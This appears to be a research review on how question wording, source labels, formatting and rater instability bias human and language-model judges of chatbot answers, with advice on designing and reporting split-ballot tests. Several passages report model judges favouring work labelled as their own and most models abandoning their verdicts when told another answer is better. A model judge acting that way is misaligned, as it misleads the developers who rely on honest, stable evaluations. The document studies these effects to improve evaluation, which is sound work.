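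When selections were unlabelled, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than those of other models. Nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so this gap alone doesn't show favouritism. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, judges preferred their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

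The researchers then added labels to selections that each judge had rated about equally. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher, or about 7% of the scale's range, when it was described as "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model". The real source made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label. Six raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections attributed to another model, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other-model label and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them under the self-label.

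To see whether this extended to ordinary text, Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the self-label raised scores for novelty by 0.24, excitement by 0.21 and overall quality by 0.20, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. A constant bonus for one's own work cannot explain the lower feasibility scores. Perhaps the label made proposals seem bolder, and the judges rated bolder ideas as less feasible, but the experiment did not test this. The feasibility effect is the smallest of the four and the least certain (p = 0.016).

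An author's name in a filename can shift a judge model's scores. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to score four documents under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but some effects on individual documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, and another 0.56 points lower. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored texts about 0.12 points lower under AI filenames than under human ones. The filenames appeared in the prompt, and a small check with an uploaded file gave different results, so the figures may not apply to every system.

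### Identical content with and without formatting

Labels add information to a request, but judges may also react to an answer's formatting. Soumik tested this with 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown, plain-text symbols that programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer came first would cancel out.

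*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) scores preference for formatting as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 0.76 means the judge chose the formatted version 88% of the time, if there are no ties. The table also shows how often the judges and two human annotators chose the formatted version in a subset of 30 pairs.

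| Judge | Preference score, 50 pairs | Chose formatted version, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted answers, but no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04 when the two answers were identical. The preference for formatting was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Headings and lists are probably more useful in a technical answer than in a story, so part of the preference could reflect a real advantage for readers.

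Soumik argues that the human comparison rules this out as the main explanation, because people chose the formatted version much less often. But the comparison used only two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The results exclude a third volunteer, who clicked "Response 1" every time. The human rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which still leaves both Gemini models and Claude well above it. That margin doesn't account for how other people would choose, and two annotators are too few to represent the public.

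The gap between 57% and 97% also doesn't prove that the judge gives formatting more weight than people do. If 57 out of every 100 readers preferred the formatted version of each pair, a judge that correctly predicted the majority view would choose that version every time. But when a developer replaces a varied group of people with one judge, a slight preference in the group can become an almost unanimous verdict.

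The judges also differed on length. Soumik paired short answers with versions nearly three times as long that were meant to add no new facts. Llama and the Gemini models preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five judges could still recognise missing content, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it.

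One change to the judge's instructions seemed to weaken the preference for formatting. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, the preference score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. In the weighting model, the prompt alone would have reduced w_p, the weight on packaging. A longer prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria did not reduce either judge's preference much, and Claude's rose to 0.73. Each score comes from only 100 judgments of 50 pairs, so chance could explain much of these changes.

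### Whether people would respond the same way

None of these experiments gave people the reworded questions, so they do not directly estimate how wording would affect human raters. Some researchers have tested the effect of source labels on people and models using the same material. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both groups trusted identical content more when it was labeled as written by a human. Studies differ on which group is affected more. Models reacted more strongly than people in Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, whereas *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than models'.

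There is less reason to expect wording to shift people's judgments even in the same direction as Clef's. A person who reads "less helpful" carefully will not usually pick the more helpful response, so attentive raters almost certainly do this far less often than Clef's 67.7%. Hurried crowd workers do misread negatives, but an experiment on Clef cannot show how often. Language models learn from human writing and, in many cases, from human ratings, so some of their biases may come from people. Training could also have exaggerated those biases or added new ones.

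Results from a single judge are also more exposed to position bias than a vote among many people, unless those people share the same bias. If ten people judge the same pair and some lean towards the first answer while others lean towards the second, much of the bias cancels out in the total. Jev preferred the second position in all three tasks, which would push a whole evaluation in one direction.

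Hwang's results also reveal a weakness in checking for acquiescence by asking separate groups opposite questions, because the total depends only on the difference between double yeses and double noes:

yeses to "toxic" + yeses to "non-toxic" = 100% + items with two yeses − items with two noes

LLaMA 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two thirds of the items. Its two shares still add up to about 100.4% over the four tasks combined, close to the 100% expected from a consistent judge, because the items where it answered yes to both wordings nearly balanced those where it answered no to both. A group of human raters could produce the same total, and a researcher who saw only the averages would not know how many of their individual judgments depended on the wording.

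## Whether raters hold stable preferences for a question to measure

People whose judgments change with the question may have a preference that a poor question distorts. A better question would then measure that preference more accurately, and averaging over several sensible wordings might be more accurate still. Alternatively, they may have had no preference until they were asked, and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. In that case no wording is neutral, and the average over several wordings is no more correct than any one of them. In the weighting model, raters with settled preferences bring their own weights on substance and packaging, which the question shifts slightly, while raters without settled preferences get most of their weights from the question.

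Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out what kind of answers raters have given before deciding how to combine them. They place responses on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give only because the form requires one. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, fall in between and carry a weak signal. Genuine preferences stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and they predict what people do. Measurement artifacts are a separate category that covers mistakes such as misreading the task.

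The idea of a non-attitude comes from Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect most raters to have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better than another. They worry more about questions of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

### Asking the same person twice

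A direct way to check whether preferences are stable is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had originally rated it "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". Experiments that reword questions for people therefore need exact repeats as a baseline, just as experiments on automated judges do.

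The 68% fits both views. Suppose raters have a mild preference in every pair and pick the answer they favour 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, they will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If they instead have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest, they will also make the same choice twice in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of pairs. A third judgment would not distinguish the two views, because under both, raters would make three identical choices in 52% of pairs. With four judgments, raters would choose each answer twice in 15% of pairs if their preferences were mild, and in 24% if they had firm preferences in some pairs and guessed in the rest.

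Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Their ratings for similarity of meaning were the same in 19 of 24 cases and within one point in the other five. Similarity is easier to judge consistently than preference, since raters don't have to decide what matters. The result suggests that people can repeat a judgment about AI text when the question is about something definite.

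### Three scores for one greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, a collection of chatbot ratings called PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54.

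The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They based this partly on whether they could imagine anyone holding a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but their rule nearly guarantees that result. The person who rated the greeting may have known it was fine without knowing what number a fine greeting deserves. And because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 57% classed as non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

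They also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but this probably overstates the problem. The main analysis covers 683 similar pairs, 20% of which had conflicting scores. An appendix uses the same similarity cutoff but covers 43,933 pairs, 55% of which had conflicting scores. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each prompt, and 29,347 answers in sets of four would make about 44,000 pairs within those sets. So the larger group seems to consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to score differently.

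The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording, and 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. For two of the pairs, the group averages were nearly identical, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the third, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65.

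The more frightening version was an instruction to ignore alarms, while the other was a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone who knows little about reactors may not realise that these are the same request, and so could rate them very differently even with firm views about nuclear accidents.

### What filtering removes

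According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points. The results in their appendix support smaller effects. Keeping only the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of both, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

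A small change can flip many verdicts in this dataset because Li, Mire and colleagues chose borderline requests, aiming for 64% to come from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Many would therefore be close to the 50-point line between "harmful" and "not harmful".

It is also doubtful that the filter removes noise. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

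inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

In an invented example, one rater gives five privacy requests 20 points each and five self-harm requests 80 points each. The variance within each theme is zero, so this rater gets a perfect score of 0. Another rater reads each request closely and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points within both themes. This rater scores about 1.1, slightly worse than random, even if they would give the same ratings tomorrow. The filter can therefore keep raters who judge by topic and remove those who judge each request on its details, which should matter in a dataset built to contain requests at different levels of harm.

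The filter also favors stricter raters, since people with lower inconsistency scores rated requests as more harmful overall (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the data too permissive, but the upper limit of the scale could produce some of this correlation. If strict raters give almost every request about child harm close to 100 points, their ratings within that theme can't vary much. Removing the "inconsistent" half would then remove many of the more lenient people, whose views may be just as firm.

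The inconsistency scores did not divide annotators into distinct good and bad groups, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. To show that filtering removes noise, researchers would first need to show that people with high inconsistency scores also change their minds about identical requests.

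### Swapping annotators' choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option you chose for one you rejected. In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

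Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker had picked an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed a rival answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still have had a preference. They may have preferred one answer for good reasons and then forgotten which text was which, because the page no longer showed the two side by side. Others may have noticed the swap but assumed the mistake was theirs, or seen no point in arguing with a website that was paying them. Wu's results suggest that some people did notice, since nine who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

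The explanations people wrote are even better evidence. Language models, followed by a manual check, sorted them by which answer they described:

| Explanation after a swap | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer shown instead | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

More people defended the answer they had originally chosen than the substitute on the screen. These people had kept their original reasons, even though they didn't object to the swap. The 21% who defended the substitute give more reason to doubt that preferences are stable, but the page had asked them to explain why that text was better, and most texts have something to praise.

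The 91% is also not an error rate for preference data, because workers made their choices before the swap and an ordinary annotation site would have saved those choices. Wu's experiment shows that a written explanation is poor evidence of why somebody chose an answer, which matters for any study that infers raters' criteria from their comments. Wu could have tested whether the preferences themselves were weak by showing workers the same pairs again later. In an earlier study with faces, people's later choices shifted towards the faces they had been falsely told they preferred. A similar shift with chatbot answers would be much stronger evidence that raters construct their preferences.

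### Automated judges told they chose differently

Wu also tested 15 language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly thanked it, in the next message, for preferring the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

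This was an easier test than the human one, because the models could still read their own choice and explanation in the conversation. When Wu had them give a letter without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the claim, while six still almost never did.

Most models switched when the message described their choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the 13 models that received this message as intended, the median rate of switching was 91%. The answers had not changed, so the models were responding to the other party's opinion. A model's ability to remember its verdict therefore doesn't show that the verdict is stable.

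Wu reports that models were more likely to accept the false claim when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as "strong" if it matched the human label in the dataset and "weak" if it didn't. A model can confidently disagree with people, so this result may have little to do with how strong its preference was.

### What unstable labels do to reward models

To see how much unstable labels matter in training, Wu reversed some of the labels in the Anthropic dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for the better and worse answers, while halving the gap in the larger model took 33%. But reversing 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better answer by only 4.5 points.

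The formula for reward models explains most of this difference. If p is the true chance that raters prefer answer A, and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, the data will show

recorded preference for A = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

With p at 80% and s at 30%, the recorded preference is 62%. This corresponds to a reward score gap of 0.49 instead of 1.39, with A still ahead. Random reversals shrink the gap but don't change the order as long as s is below 50%. Real training data are limited, however, so some pairs do change order. The smaller model ranked about 11% of pairs differently after Wu reversed 10% of labels, and 20% differently after Wu reversed 30%.

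Unstable labels may also give an answer's presentation more influence on its reward. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Perhaps length is easy enough for a model to learn even when random labels obscure subtler qualities. A developer with unreliable raters could then end up with a model that favours long answers more than the raters did.

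Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The first case is closer to a biased question that pushes all close decisions the wrong way than to raters who have no preference. People are least consistent about close pairs, but a rater with no preference picks each answer about half the time, which doesn't train a model toward either one. Wu reversed every close pair, which systematically trains the model toward the wrong answer.

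### Changes in the rater's state

An otherwise stable preference could also change temporarily because the rater is tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. These raters would then weigh the same answers to the same question differently than before.

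If a share f of judgments comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the average chance rises by f × δ. If 20% of judgments are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47. Collecting more labels would not remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

Shared working conditions would also make the raters less informative as a group:

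effective number of raters = number of raters / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

If a developer has 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much evidence as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average harder to measure precisely, but it doesn't change the size of the shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested any part of this framework on data, and the numbers above are only illustrations. Their evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and they acknowledge that little is known about the working conditions of people who compare chatbot answers. Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters. They expect raters' preference for comforting answers to grow with exposure to distressing material, but testing this requires companies'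 private records. The other four predictions are about the behaviour of finished models, which could also be warm and comforting because their developers wanted them to be.

A planned pilot study would measure comforting language in three versions of one open model. Even a successful pilot would show only that the measurements work.

The closest evidence on drift comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), in which annotators labelled political text in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell in the later batches, and confusion increased between all the labels. This suggests that the annotators' work got worse over time, but it doesn't support the shift towards one kind of answer that the rater-state hypothesis requires.

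### Telling real differences from unstable answers

Raters can disagree even when each of them is sure. Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and 50 choose each. Half may firmly prefer bluntness and half gentleness, or all 100 may have chosen at random. If everyone votes again, the firm raters will all repeat their choices, but only about half of the guessers will. A developer could reasonably offer two styles of chatbot to the firm raters, but there would be no point in doing so for the guessers.

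Researchers can also look for a pattern within one person's answers. For *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people judged 30 emotional scenarios each and often disagreed. The researchers compared each person's answers with those of others who had judged the same scenarios, then split that person's scenarios randomly in half. The person's differences from the group in one half tended to reappear in the other, which would not happen if people answered at random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise attributes much of the disagreement in its case study to lasting differences between annotators. Both results show that low agreement is weak evidence of non-attitudes, though neither is about preferences between chatbot answers.

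For judgments of harm, Li, Mire and colleagues found that annotators' traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. The rest of the disagreement could come from personal values that the survey didn't capture or from unstable answers. Splitting each person's 150 ratings in half, as in the emotion study, would help separate these explanations without collecting new data.

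Timing can also help identify genuine differences of opinion, which should not depend on how long people have been working. In every batch, the Setswana annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the researchers attributed to indirect criticism that is hard to classify. The broader confusion appeared only in the later batches.

Repeated answers can't show whether raters have different values or just understand the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be as consistent as someone who always takes it to mean supportive, and the two will keep disagreeing even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Interviews can reveal such misunderstandings, as they did with "honesty" in the Fraunhofer comparison of response formats. A researcher could also give a random half of the raters a precise definition and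 see whether they disagree with each other less than the other half do.

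## How to test whether an evaluation's result depends on its question

A split-ballot experiment can show whether an evaluation's result depends on its question. Without one, it is hard to know why two evaluations disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to medical questions, and the specialised tool OpenEvidence beat Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. An earlier evaluation, in which 12 physicians scored answers one at a time against a rubric, had put general-purpose models ahead on several qualities. The two evaluations also used different medical questions and different kinds of graders, so the difference between comparing answers and scoring them individually is only one possible explanation.

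### Building the pairs

Researchers should first write down what the rating is meant to measure. A developer who wants to claim that a model is more accurate should ask about accuracy, while one who wants to know which answer customers would choose should ask about preference. The intended measure also determines whether a change in results between two wordings would be bias. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer has fewer factual errors?" should produce the same winner, but "Which answer is better?" could reasonably produce a different one.

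The next step is to build pairs of answers in which correctness and presentation vary independently, because they rarely do in answers taken straight from models. Feng's comparisons, for example, can't separate length from accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer 83% of the time and came last on all five questions, including accuracy, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer.

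*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains more useful pairs, although they were used to test reward models instead of people. For most prompts, GPT-4o produced both a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, and in three of them the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that judges content should do well on all nine, while one that relies on length or formatting will do badly on those three.

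For a test with people, two styles are enough. Each prompt then has four answers: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The polished version should add only headings, bold type and similar features. Liu and colleagues' short answers were summaries, so they also left out some substance. Good pairs take work to make. Liu and colleagues started with 519 factual chat prompts and kept fewer than 200 after checking that one answer was right and the other contained the planted error.

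### Running the experiment

Each rater should see only one version of the question, chosen at random. The groups seeing each version should work on the same days. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a finding that the same crowd evaluation can give different results on different days of the week.

Deleting names is not enough to hide which tool or model wrote an answer. Feng and colleagues gave every answer the same layout and randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see no citations, because a tool's choice of sources might identify it. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) removed formatting marks from transcripts before psychiatrists rated them. It could not hide the length of each conversation, so it tested separately whether length was related to the ratings. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated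 answers without seeing the models' names, but they had earlier submitted all the questions to the ten models themselves and may have recognised some answers.

Researchers who want to know what raters guessed about the source should ask after the last rating, on a page that doesn't let raters go back. To test how asking about the source affects ratings, they can randomly assign another group to answer that question before rating.

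A computer should randomize the order of the pairs and which answer in each pair appears on the left. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) randomized both when people compared how confidently two texts stated the same scientific claim. Each rater should also judge a few pairs again later in the session, as a baseline.

Asking the same question again can't show whether a result depends on how the question is framed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model labelled both properties together, handled six tweets at once or stated its confidence. Median agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. Someone who repeated only one design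 would therefore have overestimated how stable the labels were.

Researchers can't test a design on models and assume that people will respond the same way. When models labelled offensiveness and a second property together rather than separately, the share of tweets they called offensive rose by 2.7 percentage points, whereas for people it fell by 6.0 points.

Finally, someone has to establish which answers are correct without relying on the raters. Liu and colleagues used software tests for code, known answers for mathematics and human checkers for chat. Checking long factual answers can be expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a detailed procedure that, for each 300-word text, took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. At that price, checking four answers to each of 50 prompts would cost $6,000.

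Raters should not see the results of this check. In *Response drift*, participants scored each answer beside an expert-validated reference answer. That is a good way to grade models, but it is unsuitable for this test because raters who can see the correct answer have less reason to rely on how an answer is presented.

A few easy pairs with known answers can identify raters who aren't paying attention. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, required automated judges to get at least 75% of such pairs right before their other judgments counted. When the raters are people, researchers should apply the same rule to every version of the question and report how many raters it removed from each version's group.

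### How many raters the test needs

In an invented example, every pair contains a polished but wrong answer and a plain but correct one. Raters choose the wrong answer 70% of the time when asked "Which is better?" and 60% of the time when asked "Which has fewer factual errors?" To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need

judgments per question = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

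The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a shift half as large needs about four times as many judgments.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, as do those of raters who share working conditions. To correct for this, researchers multiply the formula's result by the design effect. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each question then needs about 671 judgments, which takes 68 raters, or 136 people for the whole experiment. Asking each person for fewer judgments reduces the total number needed but requires more people.

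| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Judgments per question | Raters per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 495 | 99 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 671 | 68 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 52 |

The chance of detecting a shift also depends on the number of pairs. Suppose the effect of the question varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 68 raters per question but only 40 different pairs, the chance of detecting the average shift falls from 80% to about 65%. With 200 pairs, it is about 77%.

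Many published evaluations would be too small for this test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated experiments that allowed for differences among both raters and items, and found that a common design, with three workers rating 100 items, would usually miss a difference between models smaller than a fifth of the scale. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers and found that the median was still three annotators, with 170 samples. If researchers split three annotators between two questions, one question would have only one annotator, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the question from that person's habits.

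An evaluation large enough to find a winner may still be too small to show whether the winner depends on the question. By the standard formula, distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 194 independent judgments (Qian suggests a more cautious 300). Detecting a ten-point difference between the results of two questions takes 706 across both questions.

### What a fall from 70% to 60% means

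Suppose the experiment produces these results. The ten-point difference has a margin of error of about seven points, so the result does depend on the question, but the true shift could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Raters also chose the wrong answer more than half the time under both questions, so packaging influenced them more than correctness did, and switching to the narrower question would reduce the problem but not solve it.

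Only the 60% is an error rate, because raters asked which answer is better may have noticed the error and still preferred the clearer answer. Both percentages also depend on how obvious the errors in the pairs are, since hardly anyone would have chosen the wrong answers if they had put Paris in Germany.

Raters may have chosen the wrong answer less often because they found the narrower question too hard, not because it made them pay more attention to the facts. If half of them guessed and the rest still chose the wrong answer 70% of the time, the wrong answer would be chosen in 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60% of pairs.

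The pairs in which the correct answer is also the polished one can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose raters choose that answer 90% of the time when asked which is better. If half of them guess under the narrower question, that rate will drop to 70%. If they are instead giving more weight to the facts, the rate should stay around 90%. Raters who guess will also repeat fewer of their choices when they see the same pairs again.

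A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the question makes no difference. If the difference were four points with the same margin of error, the true shift could still be as large as 11 points. Researchers should report that range.

### When scores move and rankings don't

Changing the question can affect scores without affecting the ranking, or the other way round. The table gives invented average ratings for three models under three questions.

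| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| B | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Question 2 lowers every score by one point and leaves the order unchanged, so it matters only to someone who uses a fixed cut-off, such as 7. Question 3 leaves the overall average unchanged but moves B ahead of A to the top of the leaderboard, although a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

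Reiter and colleagues note that comparisons between groups are safer when everyone uses the same design, but only if the design affects all groups equally. The same applies to model rankings. A question that penalises only models with long answers can change the order.

In Feng's evaluation, OpenEvidence came first on all five questions, but the order of Claude and Gemini changed with the question. On accuracy, Claude's wins minus its losses came to −1.5% of its comparisons and Gemini's to −2.1%, so they were practically tied. On usefulness for clinical care, the figures were −13.7% for Claude and +3.5% for Gemini. Physicians probably found the two about equally accurate and Gemini more useful. The same physicians answered both questions about each pair, so this wasn't a split-ballot experiment, and their answer to one question could have influenced their answer to the other.

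### Realism, missed qualities and cost

Blind rating can remove information that people would use in practice. Most physicians in Feng and colleagues' study saw no citations but had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 percentage points, on that question. Without citations, physicians could judge only by any sources mentioned in the text or by their general impression of the answer. The physicians who did see citations gave broadly similar results. Randomly assigning some raters to a more realistic display, as Feng and colleagues did, is a good compromise when hiding the source would also hide something useful.

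A narrow question can miss important qualities. "It depends on your circumstances" contains no factual errors, so a model trained only on answers to the question about errors might say very little. Asking several narrow questions covers more, but raters' answers to one can affect their answers to the next. Gehrmann and colleagues report that collecting the judgments in separate tasks makes them less correlated but costs more. If there is money for only two questions, the most useful pair is probably a broad question and a narrow one that matches the main claim.

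The number of raters needed also grows quickly with the number of wordings. Testing three wordings involves three comparisons, so researchers need a stricter significance threshold to avoid extra false alarms. Detecting the same ten-point shift then takes about 90 raters per wording, or 270 in total, roughly twice as many as for two wordings. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs, but warn that two can't show the full range of possible results. A developer who runs the same evaluation every month could test several wordings once, then repeat the test when the raters or the kinds of answers change.

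### What researchers should report

Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each paper and typically found seven. About half the papers gave the raters' guidelines, 9% reported a measure of statistical uncertainty, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The 20 details did not include whether the researchers tried another wording of the question.

In *HEDS 3.0*, a datasheet for human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2024) ask researchers to report the exact question that raters saw. They also ask researchers to match each criterion, such as "fluency", to a standard definition, giving the question more weight than the criterion's name. For automated judges, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends publishing the prompts, and Reiter and colleagues also recommend reporting the model version and other settings.

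Researchers who publish an evaluation should disclose:

- what they meant the rating to measure, and whether they decided this before collecting data
- the exact wording of every question, with its definitions and response options, in the order raters saw them
- what else raters saw or were told, including examples, source labels, citations and the purpose of the ratings
- how many raters took part, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how many judgments each person made
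- who ran the data collection, and whether they had a stake in the result (OpenEvidence conducted the survey that it won, using a plan agreed with Feng and colleagues)
- how they chose or built the answers, and who checked that the correct ones were correct
- how they assigned questions and answer positions, and how often raters repeated their own choices
- the results for every wording they tried, including those that made no difference, with margins of error that allow for several judgments by the same person
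- how many raters or judgments they excluded from each group, and why
- for an automated judge, the full prompt, the model version, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), how many items it judged at once and the date
- the individual judgments, without raters' names, so that others can repeat the analysis
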